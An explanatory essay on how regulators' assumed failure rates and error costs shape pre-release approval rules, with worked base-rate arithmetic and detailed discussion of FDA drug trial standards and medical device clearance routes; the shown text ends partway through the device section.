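# How Assumed Failure Rates Shape Approval Before Release: Drugs, Devices, Pesticides, Aircraft and AI

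## How a failure rate enters an approval decision

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States or Europe must first test it, then get a government agency to review the results and approve the sale. Pesticides, airliners and the riskier medical devices go through similar reviews. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. Under their definition, a regulator can require a firm to test before taking some further step, such as releasing a product, and can use the resulting data to forbid that step. An agency with only one of these powers does not practise approval regulation. The best-known approval regulator is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In recent years academics, companies and campaigners have proposed something similar for the most capable general-purpose AI models, but Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the template fits,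 partly because a regulator would struggle to define the regulated product.

Every approval review assumes something about how many of the submitted products would turn out badly if released. The more of them an agency expects to fail, the more evidence it has reason to demand before letting them through. Legislators seldom state the figure, so anyone who wants it must infer it from the rules. This is difficult because a strict rule can also come from the belief that failures would be terrible, even if rare.

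### The terms

A failure here is a product that would do unacceptable harm if released, or would not do what the regulator approved it to do. The base rate, or failure rate, is the share of products entering review that are failures, before anyone sees the review's own test results. Where no official figure exists, we can infer the base rate that would make a regime's rules sensible. We call this the assumed failure rate.

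A regulator can go wrong in two ways. A false approval releases a failure. A false rejection blocks or delays a sound product. How often each happens depends partly on the test: its sensitivity is the share of failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound products that it passes. (Drug statisticians use the opposite convention, in which a "positive" trial means that the drug works, so their "Type I error" is a false approval.)

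Changing the threshold for a positive result raises sensitivity only by lowering specificity, or the reverse, if the evidence stays the same. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) illustrate this with mammograms in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*. A radiologist who orders follow-up whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and send 20 of every 100 healthy women for unnecessary follow-up. Lowering the threshold to 2% might raise those numbers to 95 and 50. Only better evidence reduces both missed cancers and false alarms.

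A regulatory system also needs a default, which determines whether a product can be sold if nobody proves anything. The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence that overturns the default. A single agency can apply different defaults to different products. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The FDA also inspects foods but does not generally act as their gatekeeper, as Carpenter (2024) notes in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

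### One test at three failure rates

Suppose a regulator runs a test on 1,000 products, and the test catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of sound products. If the failure rate is 10%, 100 of the products are failures and 900 are sound. The test flags 90 of the failures and 90 of the sound products, so half of the 180 flagged products are sound. The other 820 products pass, and 10 of them, or about 1.2%, are failures.

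Now keep the test and change the failure rate.

| Failure rate | Failures that pass | Sound products that pass | Failures among those that pass | Failures flagged | Sound products flagged | Sound products among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 810 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 10 | 810 | 1.2% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 899.1 | 0.01% | 0.9 | 99.9 | 99% |

(The fractions in the last row are averages. With one failure in 1,000 products, the test catches it nine times in ten.)

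The test is equally accurate in every row, but at a 90% failure rate, a product that passes has no more than an even chance of being sound. At a 0.1% failure rate, nearly every flag is a false alarm.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a similar table of expected results in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The council imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a lie detector more accurate than any real one. If the test were set to catch 8 of the spies, it would also flag 1,598 loyal employees. Reducing that number to 39 would mean missing 8 of the spies. With a somewhat weaker test, a person who fails has an 81% chance of being deceptive among criminal suspects of whom half are guilty, but only a 0.4% chance in a population where one person in 1,000 is deceptive. The council found that the base rate, meaning the share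 of people tested who are deceptive, affects the number of false alarms per person correctly caught far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold for failing.

### The decision rule

The table gives the chance that a product is a failure. It does not tell the regulator what to do, because that depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability of failure once the test results are in. Releasing the product costs, on average, *p* times the cost of a false approval. Refusing it costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false rejection. Refusal is the cheaper choice when the first product is larger, which rearranges to:

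refuse release when *p* / (1 − *p*) > (cost of a false rejection) / (cost of a false approval)

The left side is the odds of failure after testing. Each cost is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, show why this difference matters using a disease that has no effective treatment. Even if the disease is dreadful, missing it does the patient little extra harm, because a correct diagnosis would not have led to effective treatment.

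Odds make the arithmetic easy because a test result multiplies them. The test in the example is nine times as likely to flag a failure as a sound product, so a flag multiplies the odds of failure by nine, and a pass divides them by nine.

If a regulator considers a false approval ten times as bad as a false rejection, the right-hand side of the rule is 1/10. At a failure rate of 10%, the odds of failure start at 1 to 9. A flag raises them to 1 to 1 and a pass lowers them to 1 to 81, so the regulator should follow the test. At 90%, even a product that passes has odds of 1 to 1, so the regulator should refuse it. At 0.1%, a flag raises the odds only to about 1 to 111, so the regulator should release flagged products too, unless a more accurate follow-up test is available.

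For this test and these costs, a result can change the decision only if the failure rate is between roughly 1.1% and 47%. Below that range, the regulator might as well release everything untested. Above it, the regulator should refuse everything or find a better test. In a well-known medical version of this idea, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat patients below the lower threshold, test those between the two, and treat those above the higher one without testing.

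### Why nobody can read the rate off the rule

A regulator might refuse even products that pass the test and insist on more evidence. If 90% of products are failures, that policy makes sense when a false approval does more harm than a false rejection. If 10% are failures, a false approval must do more than 81 times as much harm, and at 0.1% the multiple is about 9,000. Regulators with these three beliefs could write identical rules, and an outsider could not tell from the rules whether a regulator expects many failures or considers a false approval especially harmful.

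Kaivanto and Steel examine when 5% is the best threshold for the convention that researchers accept a finding only if chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. For a fairly accurate test, it is best when the odds that a hypothesis is false before anyone tests it, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from wrongly accepting a hypothesis to the harm from wrongly rejecting one, equal 3.63. If false hypotheses outnumber true ones two to one, the 5% threshold suits a field in which wrong acceptance is about 1.8 times as harmful as wrong rejection. If they outnumber true ones ten to one, the same threshold suits a field in which wrong acceptance is only about a third as harmful. With a much weaker test, the product has to be 1.36 instead. The threshold alone therefore doesn't reveal the assumed rate of false hypotheses, the relative harm of the two errors or the accuracy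 of the test.

The drug approval model in Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015) also multiplies the odds that a drug works by the harm of rejecting a good drug relative to approving a bad one. The approval threshold depends on these two quantities only through their product, so doubling either has the same effect.

Kaivanto and Steel take a 1971 estimate that missing a case of tuberculosis is 400 times as bad as a false alarm. They apply the same ratio to three populations, using one hypothetical test.

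| Population | Share with tuberculosis | Best share of healthy people to flag | Share of cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | 1.6% | 14% |
| Romania, 2006 | 0.12% | 10% | 40% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia, 2009 | 0.87% | 78% | 96% |

The whole difference between the last two columns comes from the base rate, because American doctors are assumed to care exactly as much about missed cases as the other doctors do. Seen alone, those columns could suggest that American doctors care far less.

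Kaivanto and Steel call the base rate a much more powerful lever than the costs. That is probably right for diseases, since prevalence can vary enormously between populations. But the rule treats odds and cost ratios alike. If one kind of failure is a thousand times rarer than another and a thousand times worse, the two differences nearly cancel. So there is no general reason to expect the base rate to matter more than the costs for products whose failure could be catastrophic.

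To separate the assumed failure rate from the harm attributed to each kind of error, an analyst needs an independent measurement of at least one of them, such as a record of how past products turned out or a separate estimate of the harm. Even then, the result is a reconstruction. Kaivanto and Steel note that the values implicit in a threshold are those that would justify it, which need not be the reasons anyone adopted it. Some thresholds survive out of convenience or inertia. Assumed failure rates call for the same caution, since a legislature may never have had a number in mind.

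### Where the assumption can sit

The assumed failure rate most visibly affects the default, which is how a regulator treats a product before any test. At that point the odds of failure are the base-rate odds, so the rule applies to them directly. If a false approval is ten times as bad as a false rejection, keeping untested products off the market makes sense when more than about 9% of them are failures. If a false approval is far worse than that, the same default makes sense at a much lower failure rate. The burden of proof can also be justified without relying on the failure rate or the severity of harm. Carpenter and Ezell describe a model of approval in which the firm starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does, and they note that a demanding regulator gives firms a reason to test more than they otherwise would. That is an argument for putting the burden on firms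 even if most products are sound.

A regulator can also account for a high expected failure rate by requiring more evidence. In the earlier example with a 90% failure rate, one pass leaves the odds of failure at 1 to 1. If the regulator requires three passes and the tests are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, the same as after a single pass at a 10% failure rate. However, only 73% of sound products pass all three tests. Prior expectations already enter trial design in this way. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a blog post on the agency's plans for statistics that formally combine earlier information with trial data, points out that researchers using traditional methods rely on prior information when they decide how many patients to enrol.

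Assumed failure rates also affect which products are reviewed at all. Exempting a category implies that its products fail too rarely, or too mildly, to justify a test. Categories that are too broad can also lead to errors. Tuberculosis can be up to 17 times as common in US prisons as in the general population, and Kaivanto and Steel argue that a doctor who applies the general threshold to prisoners in effect places a lower value on their lives. Using a single rule for close copies of old products and wholly new ones has the same defect if the two groups fail at different rates.

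Monitoring after release can reduce the harm from a false approval. A regulator who can spot a failure early and withdraw the product can accept higher odds of failure. If monitoring cuts the harm to a fifth, the acceptable odds rise fivefold. A light review before release may therefore reflect confidence in recalls rather than a belief that the products rarely fail. That confidence may be misplaced. Companies had committed to 85 follow-up studies for drugs the FDA approved in 2008 and had fulfilled 26 of them by 2013, according to a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite. Monitoring also does not help when the harm is irreversible.

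### Failure rates come in different units

Failure rates from different regimes can't be compared without conversion because they have different denominators. A drug failure rate may be per candidate entering trials, a medical device rate per marketed product, a pesticide rate per substance and use, and an aircraft rate per flight hour.

The failure rate is lower among marketed products than among candidates because the review screens out some of the failures. In the 1,000-product example, a failure rate of 90% among candidates becomes 50% among marketed products, and 10% becomes 1.2%. If the review is good, the rate among marketed products can therefore be low even when the rate among candidates is high. Withdrawal records understate the rate among marketed products, since they count only the failures that somebody noticed and acted on.

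The same pesticides can have very different failure rates depending on what counts as one product. Suppose ten substances have twenty uses each, and each substance is unsafe in exactly one use. The failure rate is 5% if each use of a substance counts separately, but 100% if each substance counts as one product, on the strict view that one unsafe use makes the substance a failure.

Rates per hour need the largest conversion. Suppose an aircraft design has a dangerous fault that occurs once in every ten million flight hours. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulates 75,000 hours, so its lifetime chance of the fault is about 0.75%. A fleet of 1,000 such aircraft would have an average of 7.5 occurrences, and the chance of at least one is over 99.9%. A passenger, an airline with a single aircraft and a regulator who certifies designs could therefore each correctly quote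 a different number for the same fault.

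## New drugs: most candidates are expected to fail

A company must prove that a new drug is safe and that it works before it can sell the drug in the US. Since all drugs have side effects, the FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks in the intended use. The statute sets a separate standard for proving that a drug works, called "substantial evidence".

Congress introduced the safety requirement in 1938 and added proof of effect in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. The statutory definition, as quoted in the FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The controls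 are meant to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. For decades the FDA generally took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two trials. In 1997 Congress let the agency accept one trial together with "confirmatory evidence" from other sources.

After laboratory and animal tests, a company tests a candidate drug in people in three phases. In Phase I, it gives the drug to a small number of people, often healthy volunteers, to find out what dose they can tolerate. In Phase II, it gives the drug to patients with the disease and looks for early signs of an effect. In Phase III, hundreds or thousands of patients receive either the drug or a comparison treatment, which may be a placebo. The application for approval rests mainly on what are called pivotal trials, which are usually Phase III trials.

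### Drugs sold on proof of safety alone

The 1962 law also covered drugs that companies had brought to market since 1938 without having to prove that they worked, which gave the FDA an unusual chance to measure a failure rate. The FDA asked the National Research Council to judge these drugs, and in the Drug Efficacy Study the council's expert panels reviewed more than 3,000 products and some 16,000 claims about what they could treat. By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051, or about 31%, ineffective, meaning that they lacked adequate evidence of any effect. The other 167 cases were still open.

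"Ineffective" means that nobody had produced substantial evidence that the product worked, so some of the 1,051 may have worked. The figure also counts products rather than substances, so one weak ingredient could add many brands to it. Still, doctors had been prescribing these drugs for years, and the ones without evidence had stayed on the market despite that experience. If three in ten untested drugs are failures, then under the decision rule it is better to keep them all off the market once a false approval does a little more than twice as much harm as a false rejection.

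A failure rate of three in ten is probably much too low for the candidates companies develop now. The older products included many copies and combinations of familiar substances, and all of them had already reached the market.

### The failure rate at each phase

The most detailed recent figures come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which covers 2014 to 2023. The chance that a drug entering a given phase will eventually be approved is the product of the success rates for that phase and every later one. The last column uses the decision rule to give the ratio of harm from a false approval to harm from a false rejection above which a regulator who knew nothing else about the drug should refuse it.

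| Stage the drug is entering | Passes this stage | Eventually approved | Never approved | Refuse if a false approval is at least this many times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 6.7% | 93% | 0.07 |
| Phase II | 28% | 14% | 86% | 0.17 |
| Phase III | 55% | 51% | 49% | 1.0 |
| Regulatory review | 92% | 92% | 8% | 11.5 |

For a drug entering Phase I, a regulator would be right to refuse approval by default, almost regardless of how it weighs blocking a good drug against releasing a bad one. Refusal could be right even if the regulator considered blocking a good drug fourteen times worse. By the start of Phase III, the drug is about as likely to succeed as to fail, so the default depends on which error the regulator considers worse. Once a company has filed for approval, refusing without further review would be justified only if the regulator considered releasing a bad drug much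 worse than blocking a good one.

The figures somewhat overstate how many drugs don't work, because some that do work are never approved. Companies abandon drugs when money runs out or a competitor gets there first, and trials sometimes miss a real effect. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, put the usual benchmark for success in clinical development at 10%, and they fault earlier analyses partly for biases in the phase-by-phase method. Whether the true success rate is 7% or 10%, most candidates that enter human trials are never approved.

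An average across all diseases also hides large differences. Citeline's report of the same title puts the chance that a drug entering Phase I will be approved at 19.1% for blood disorders, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. Citeline attributes the differences to how well researchers understand the disease, whether they have a validated way to measure improvement, how much competition there is and which regulatory routes are available.

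The overall success rate has also fallen in each successive analysis, according to Norstella, and the 6.7% is an all-time low. IQVIA (2026), a health-data company, found that success rates across the industry held steady in 2025. The growing share of cancer drugs among candidates may explain part of the longer decline, since they have some of the lowest success rates.

### What one successful trial proves, and what two prove

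The customary threshold for a pivotal trial is 2.5%, one-sided, which means that a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing. This is half the familiar 5% level, which also counts flukes that make the drug look worse than the comparison. Companies also choose a trial large enough to give a drug that works a chance of passing that is usually about 80%, according to Montazerhodjat and Lo. As a test for failures, such a trial has a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 80%.

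A working drug is thus 32 times as likely to pass as a useless one (80% versus 2.5%), so one success multiplies the odds that the drug works by 32. Two successes in independent trials multiply them by 1,024.

| Chance the drug works before the trials | After one success | After two successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 91% |
| 10% | 78% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

If companies took nearly random substances into pivotal trials, a drug that succeeded in one trial would still probably be useless, and a second trial would be essential. But if half the drugs entering pivotal trials work, a drug that succeeds in one has a 97% chance of working, and a second success adds three percentage points.

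Requiring a second trial also means rejecting more drugs that work. A working drug with an 80% chance of passing each trial has only a 64% chance of passing both, so more than a third of working drugs would fail at least one. Companies can reduce that loss by running bigger trials, but these take longer and cost more.

The figure of 1,024 depends on the trials being independent. Two trials with the same design are not fully independent, because any bias in the design that favors the drug will affect both. The FDA accepts that two identical trials can provide substantial evidence, but it considers success in two differently designed trials potentially more persuasive because they are less likely to share a hidden flaw.

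### The move to a single trial

In December 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, told reporters that the agency would generally ask for one pivotal trial instead of two (The Pharma Letter, *FDA shifts to single-trial standard as broader reforms roil vaccine oversight*, 2025). The formal announcement came in February 2026, when Prasad and Makary explained the reasoning in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026). At the time, Vinay Prasad headed the FDA centre for vaccines and other biological products.

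The FDA had been moving toward single-trial approvals for years before the announcement. BioPharma Dive reported that more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the US market in 2020 did so on one pivotal trial. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 onward the most common number of supporting studies was one. The announcement mainly changed what a company can expect before it argues its case. Prasad and Makary think this matters because defaults anchor institutions as well as people.

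Prasad and Makary's central argument is that regulators should not assume a high failure rate for modern drugs. They agree that if companies tested substances of little promise, there would be a powerful reason to require two trials, because a second trial cuts false positives among inert substances from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they deny that companies do so today. Researchers now work out how a drug acts on the body and can watch its effect on biochemical markers, they argue, so there is already a good deal of evidence in a drug's favour when it reaches its pivotal trial. This argument places modern drugs in the bottom row of the table above.

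The success rates only partly support Prasad and Makary. About half the drugs entering Phase III are eventually approved, far more than one would expect if the candidates were inert substances. But the share of candidates that succeed fell over the decade to 2023, whereas one would expect it to rise if drug discovery were becoming as precise as they describe. Companies may be attempting harder diseases, which would hide an improvement. Even so, the record shows no recent drop in the failure rate large enough to make a second trial redundant where it used to be necessary. The better argument for a single trial is that the odds of success at the start of Phase III were already fairly good.

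Prasad and Makary also argue that counting trials distracts from their quality. Several trials can all mislead if they compare the drug with an outdated treatment or measure the wrong outcome, and reviewers can examine a single trial more closely. They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. They would still ask for more than one trial when a drug's mechanism is vague or nonspecific, or when the trial relies on a short-term or indirect measure of benefit or has some other weakness. A vague mechanism is a reason to expect failure, so the first exception requires more evidence when a drug is more likely to fail.

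*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills called for rigorous and consistent standards for all new products. European regulators have accepted single-trial applications since 2001, but on stricter terms. According to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wants such a trial to be exceptionally compelling, with statistical evidence considerably stronger than the usual 5% level. In September 2026 the EMA's leaders argued against making one trial a rigid default. To protect against chance findings as well as two trials at the 2.5% level, a single trial needs a threshold of about 0.06%.

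In June 2026 the FDA issued the draft guidance that contains the statutory definition quoted earlier. Comments closed in September, and the final version will replace the FDA's 1998 guidance. The draft describes two main ways to win approval with one trial. A company can combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmation from related trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Or it can run one "highly persuasive" trial and rely on early-phase results for confirmation.

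The FDA says explicitly, as regulators usually do not, that the right significance level for a highly persuasive trial "will depend on the prior (i.e., pretrial) probability of the drug being effective". Where that probability is low, for example because the disease or the drug's mechanism is poorly understood, a single trial at 2.5% may let through too many ineffective drugs. The agency gives no figures, but the effect can be calculated by assuming that a working drug has an 80% chance of passing. A drug with a 50% chance of working before the trial has a 97% chance after passing at 2.5%. For a drug that starts at 10%, the threshold would have to be about 0.28% to give the same 97% chance.

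The draft also says the FDA may accept a threshold above 2.5% for life-threatening diseases without good treatments, because rejecting or delaying a drug that works would do so much harm. For a rare and poorly understood fatal disease, this conflicts with the stricter threshold for drugs unlikely to work, and the draft has no formula for settling the conflict.

### A threshold for each disease

Montazerhodjat and Lo offer a formula for the trial size and significance threshold that minimise the total expected harm to patients. They compare the resulting thresholds with the customary 2.5%.

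In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, a drug either has a modest effect of known size or has no effect and some side effects. Releasing a useless drug exposes each patient to those side effects. Rejecting a working drug leaves each patient with the burden of the disease, as measured with the treatments already available. Both harms are scored from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), using a 2010 study of disease in the United States. The burden of a disease is its deaths plus its years lived with disability, divided by the number of people who have it or died of it. This gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The model scores every drug's side effects at 0.07, the figure for harm from medical treatment in general.

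The trial itself does harm too. If the drug is useless, the patients who receive it suffer its side effects for nothing. If it works, each additional participant delays its arrival for everyone with the disease. Altogether:

expected cost = (1 − *q*) × *c*₁ × (*N* × *a* + *n*) + *q* × *c*₂ × *N* × (*b* + *g* × *n*)

Here *q* is the chance that the drug works, *c*₁ the harm of the side effects, *c*₂ the burden of the disease and *N* the number of patients who have it. The trial has *n* patients in each group. *a* is the chance that a useless drug passes, and *b* is the chance that a working drug fails. *g* is the harm from the delay that each additional participant adds, which in the model is 0.00004 of the full harm of a rejection.

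For a trial of a given size, the best pass mark is:

pass mark = *s* / 2 − ln(*R*) / *s*

The pass mark applies to a drug's score, which is how much better the treated group did than the comparison group, measured in standard errors (the typical size of chance variation in that difference). A working drug scores *s* on average, and *s* grows with the size of the trial. *R* is the odds that the drug works, multiplied by *c*₂ / *c*₁. If *R* is 1, the best pass mark is halfway between the average scores of a useless drug and a working one. A larger *R* lowers the best pass mark and lets more drugs through.

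For pancreatic cancer with even odds, *R* is 0.71 / 0.07, or about 10. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, so *s* is about 2.8 and the pass mark is 0.587. A useless drug would beat that mark by luck 27.9% of the time. For prostate cancer, *R* is about 0.7, the best trial is more than twice as large, and the best threshold is 1.2%. By these results, the customary 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. In the 2019 journal version, Montazerhodjat, Lo and Leah Isakov give ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

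Montazerhodjat and Lo compared their thresholds with a single trial that a useless drug had a 2.5% chance of passing. Under a strict two-trial rule, that chance was about 0.06%, so the gap between that rule and their threshold for pancreatic cancer was far wider than their comparison suggests.

### Which failure rate suits a late-stage trial

Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated all these thresholds by assuming that half the drugs work. They chose even odds as a neutral starting point, consistent with the ethical principle that doctors should randomise patients only when they are unsure which treatment is better. They acknowledge that the FDA, which sees every company's applications, could make a better estimate than 50/50. They also report that if 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best threshold would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%.

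The threshold falls just as steeply when the odds get worse. If 90% of the drugs don't work, the odds that a drug works are 1 to 9, so *R* is a ninth of what it was. For pancreatic cancer, it drops from about 10 to just over 1, as if the disease were no worse than the side effects. The next table gives the formula's results at several failure rates, using the best trial size for each.

| Share of drugs in the trial that do not work | Best threshold, pancreatic cancer | Best threshold, prostate cancer |
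|---|---|---|
| 40% | 51.2% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 3.9% | 0.13% |

The 3.9% threshold assumes a larger trial than the one suited to even odds, which has 1,027 patients per group. If the trial stayed at that size, the best threshold would be 8.7%. Montazerhodjat and Lo's results for pneumonia caused by respiratory syncytial virus provide a check. The disease has a burden of 0.07, equal to that of the side effects, so its *R* is 1 at even odds. Its best threshold is 4.5%, close to the result for pancreatic cancer at a 90% failure rate.

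So most of the gap between 27.9% and 2.5% disappears if nine in ten drugs are failures. But nine in ten is roughly the failure rate for drugs entering Phase I, and the threshold applies to pivotal trials. Only about half of the drugs that reach Phase III miss approval. The share that do not work is probably smaller, since trials also reject some working drugs. If 55% of drugs pass Phase III, and a single trial passes 80% of working drugs and 2.5% of useless ones, then about 68% of the drugs must work. If the trial passes 90% of working drugs, the figure is 60%. This calculation is rough, because many Phase III programmes include more than one trial and some end for commercial reasons. But it suggests that a 50% chance that a drug works, chosen for neutrality, is a reasonable guess for the average late-stage drug and may be pessimistic.

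Cancer drugs as a group fail more often than most, so a failure rate of 70% or more in late-stage trials would not be surprising for pancreatic cancer drugs. Even then, the best threshold would be 11%, more than four times the customary one.

The formula can also be run in reverse to find the failure rate that would justify the 2.5% rule, if one accepts these estimates of harm. For pancreatic cancer, 2.5% is best when about 95% of the drugs in trials do not work. For prostate cancer, it is best when about a third do not. No regulator is likely to hold both beliefs about late-stage drugs. More plausibly, 2.5% is a convention that nobody fitted to either disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that it came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing.

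The model's assumptions about harm are also open to challenge. It uses a single figure of 0.07 for side effects, which is too low for the many cancer drugs that are highly toxic. It also leaves out money and the chance that a useless drug displaces a better treatment. If a useless pancreatic cancer drug did nine times as much harm as the model assumes, the best threshold at even odds would be 3.9%, the same as at a 90% failure rate with the original harm figure. Loosening the threshold would also encourage companies to bring weaker candidates to trial, which would raise the failure rate.

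### Letting earlier evidence in openly

In a traditional trial, the threshold limits how often useless drugs pass, whatever anyone believed beforehand. Bayesian methods start from a "prior", a statement of how likely different effects are before the trial, and update it with the trial's results. In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on using these methods for the main analysis in trials of drugs and biological products, according to Goodwin's *FDA Issues Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Methods for Clinical Trials*.

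The most notable change is that the FDA no longer insists on a fixed limit on the false positive rate when the prior contains real information, according to Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*. Companies can propose another criterion for success, such as one that weighs risks against benefits. The limit stays when the prior is uninformative, because the analysis then works much like a traditional one. Gelman and colleagues find the change logical because the false positive rate is calculated on the assumption that the drug has no effect, and strong earlier evidence may already have made that assumption doubtful.

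The choice of prior can greatly change how strong a trial's results must be. Suppose a drug either works or does not, and a company and the FDA agree that it passes if its probability of working reaches 97.5%. With a prior of 10%, the trial's results must be 351 times as likely if the drug works as if it does not. That ratio falls to 39 with a prior of 50%, and to just under 10 with a prior of 80%. A company that can get the FDA to accept 80% instead of 50% can therefore pass with a ratio a quarter as large.

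Companies could choose priors that favor their own drugs. To guard against this, Gelman and colleagues propose that the company state its prior clearly and that reviewers be able to see how far it influenced the result. They add that the parties should agree on the criterion for success in advance, and that reviewers should examine the model of the trial data as closely as the prior, since a bad model can be just as misleading.

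These rules would expose an optimistic prior, but someone at the FDA would still have to reject it. A company has good reason to present encouraging evidence about its own drug and little reason to mention how often similar drugs have failed. Gelman and colleagues suggest a method that could correct for this by treating the effect in any one trial as a draw from the range of effects in comparable trials. This moves an impressive early result closer to what such drugs usually achieve. The analysis would include the base rate if the method were applied to a whole class of drugs, including those that failed. The result would then depend on which trials count as comparable, and the differences between disease areas show how much that choice could matter.

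Another objection is that priors make approval subjective. Gelman and colleagues answer that the FDA already uses judgement, only less visibly. They cite a survey of 912 applications in which the agency did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning and approved some drugs on a second review because officials had reinterpreted the old evidence. They also point to Moderna's mRNA influenza vaccine, which the FDA refused to review in February 2026 because the company had not compared it with high-dose vaccines in older adults. The agency reversed itself a week later. Gelman and colleagues think it could have used the many earlier influenza trials to estimate the risks and benefits for older people without a new trial.

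### Harm discovered after approval

A pivotal trial is designed mainly to detect benefit and is much weaker at detecting rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case. With 1,500 people, the chance is 14%. The FDA warns in its June draft that a trial large and long enough to show that a drug works may not be enough to show that it is safe, and that the company may then need a longer or additional trial.

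*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) tracked 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of nearly 12 years, the agency took new safety action on 71 of them, or 32%. It issued 61 boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a US label, and 59 other safety alerts. Companies withdrew three products for safety reasons.

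The failure rate among approved drugs is therefore about 1.4% if only withdrawals count and 32% if every serious new warning does. The higher figure is too high because a boxed warning often means that doctors should use a good drug more carefully. The lower figure is too low because some drugs stay on sale even though their harms would have prevented approval had anyone known of them. Ineffective drugs are even harder to count, because patients who don't improve on a drug rarely seem to have been harmed by it. Prasad and Makary concede that even when the FDA required two trials by default, it approved many products that later proved ineffective or had serious safety problems.

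They expect the one-trial default to reduce such mistakes because reviewers will concentrate on a single study, and they are pairing it with a programme to collect data on drugs and devices already in use. But closer review cannot reveal rare side effects that would have appeared only if more patients had taken the drug in trials. The programme would have to find those harms after release, and companies have a poor record of completing the follow-up studies they promise.

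## Medical devices: similarity to an earlier product counts as evidence

The FDA also regulates medical devices, which range from bandages to pacemakers. Drug makers have to test a new drug in patients, but device makers can usually compare a new device with an older one instead. If the two are similar enough, the FDA clears the new one for sale, often based on laboratory tests and a written comparison, with no clinical trial.

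### Classes and routes to market

Congress created the current system in 1976. It sorts devices by the risk they pose to patients (Sarata, 2023, *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*). Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, are low risk; class II devices, such as stethoscopes, are moderate risk; and class III devices, such as silicone breast implants, are high risk.

Many low-risk devices are exempt from review. The company registers with the FDA, lists its product and follows general rules, such as those on labelling, but the agency does not examine the product before it goes on sale. About 74% of class I devices are exempt, according to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, as are some class II devices.

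Most other devices go through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute. The company must show "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use and the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source. If those characteristics differ, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

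Premarket approval is the route for class III devices. The company must use its own evidence, normally including a clinical trial, to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The remaining route, De Novo classification, is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no suitable predicate. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, later devices can use that device as their predicate.

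Any device of a type that was not on the market before the 1976 law automatically falls into class III, the strictest class, however harmless it is. It stays there unless the company shows that it is equivalent to an existing device or the FDA reclassifies it. Companies nearly always avoid this default by pointing to a similar product.

| Route | Basis for release | Submitted, fiscal year 2025 | Authorized, calendar year 2025 |
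|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Equivalence to a device on sale | 4,151 (96%) | 3,238 (98%) |
| De Novo | Own evidence, low or moderate risk | 69 (1.6%) | 27 (0.8%) |
| Premarket approval | Own evidence, normally with a trial | 90 (2.1%) | 41 (1.2%) |

The submission figures come from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The 90 includes major changes to already approved devices. The authorization figures come from a database search by Fitzgerald (2026), in *U.S. FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report on Medical Device Regulatory Activities*. Neither column includes exempt devices.

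### The assumption behind the routes

Reserving full trials for one or two devices in a hundred makes sense if most new devices resemble established ones. This approach also assumes that established devices rarely fail badly and that new devices resembling them usually fail about as rarely.

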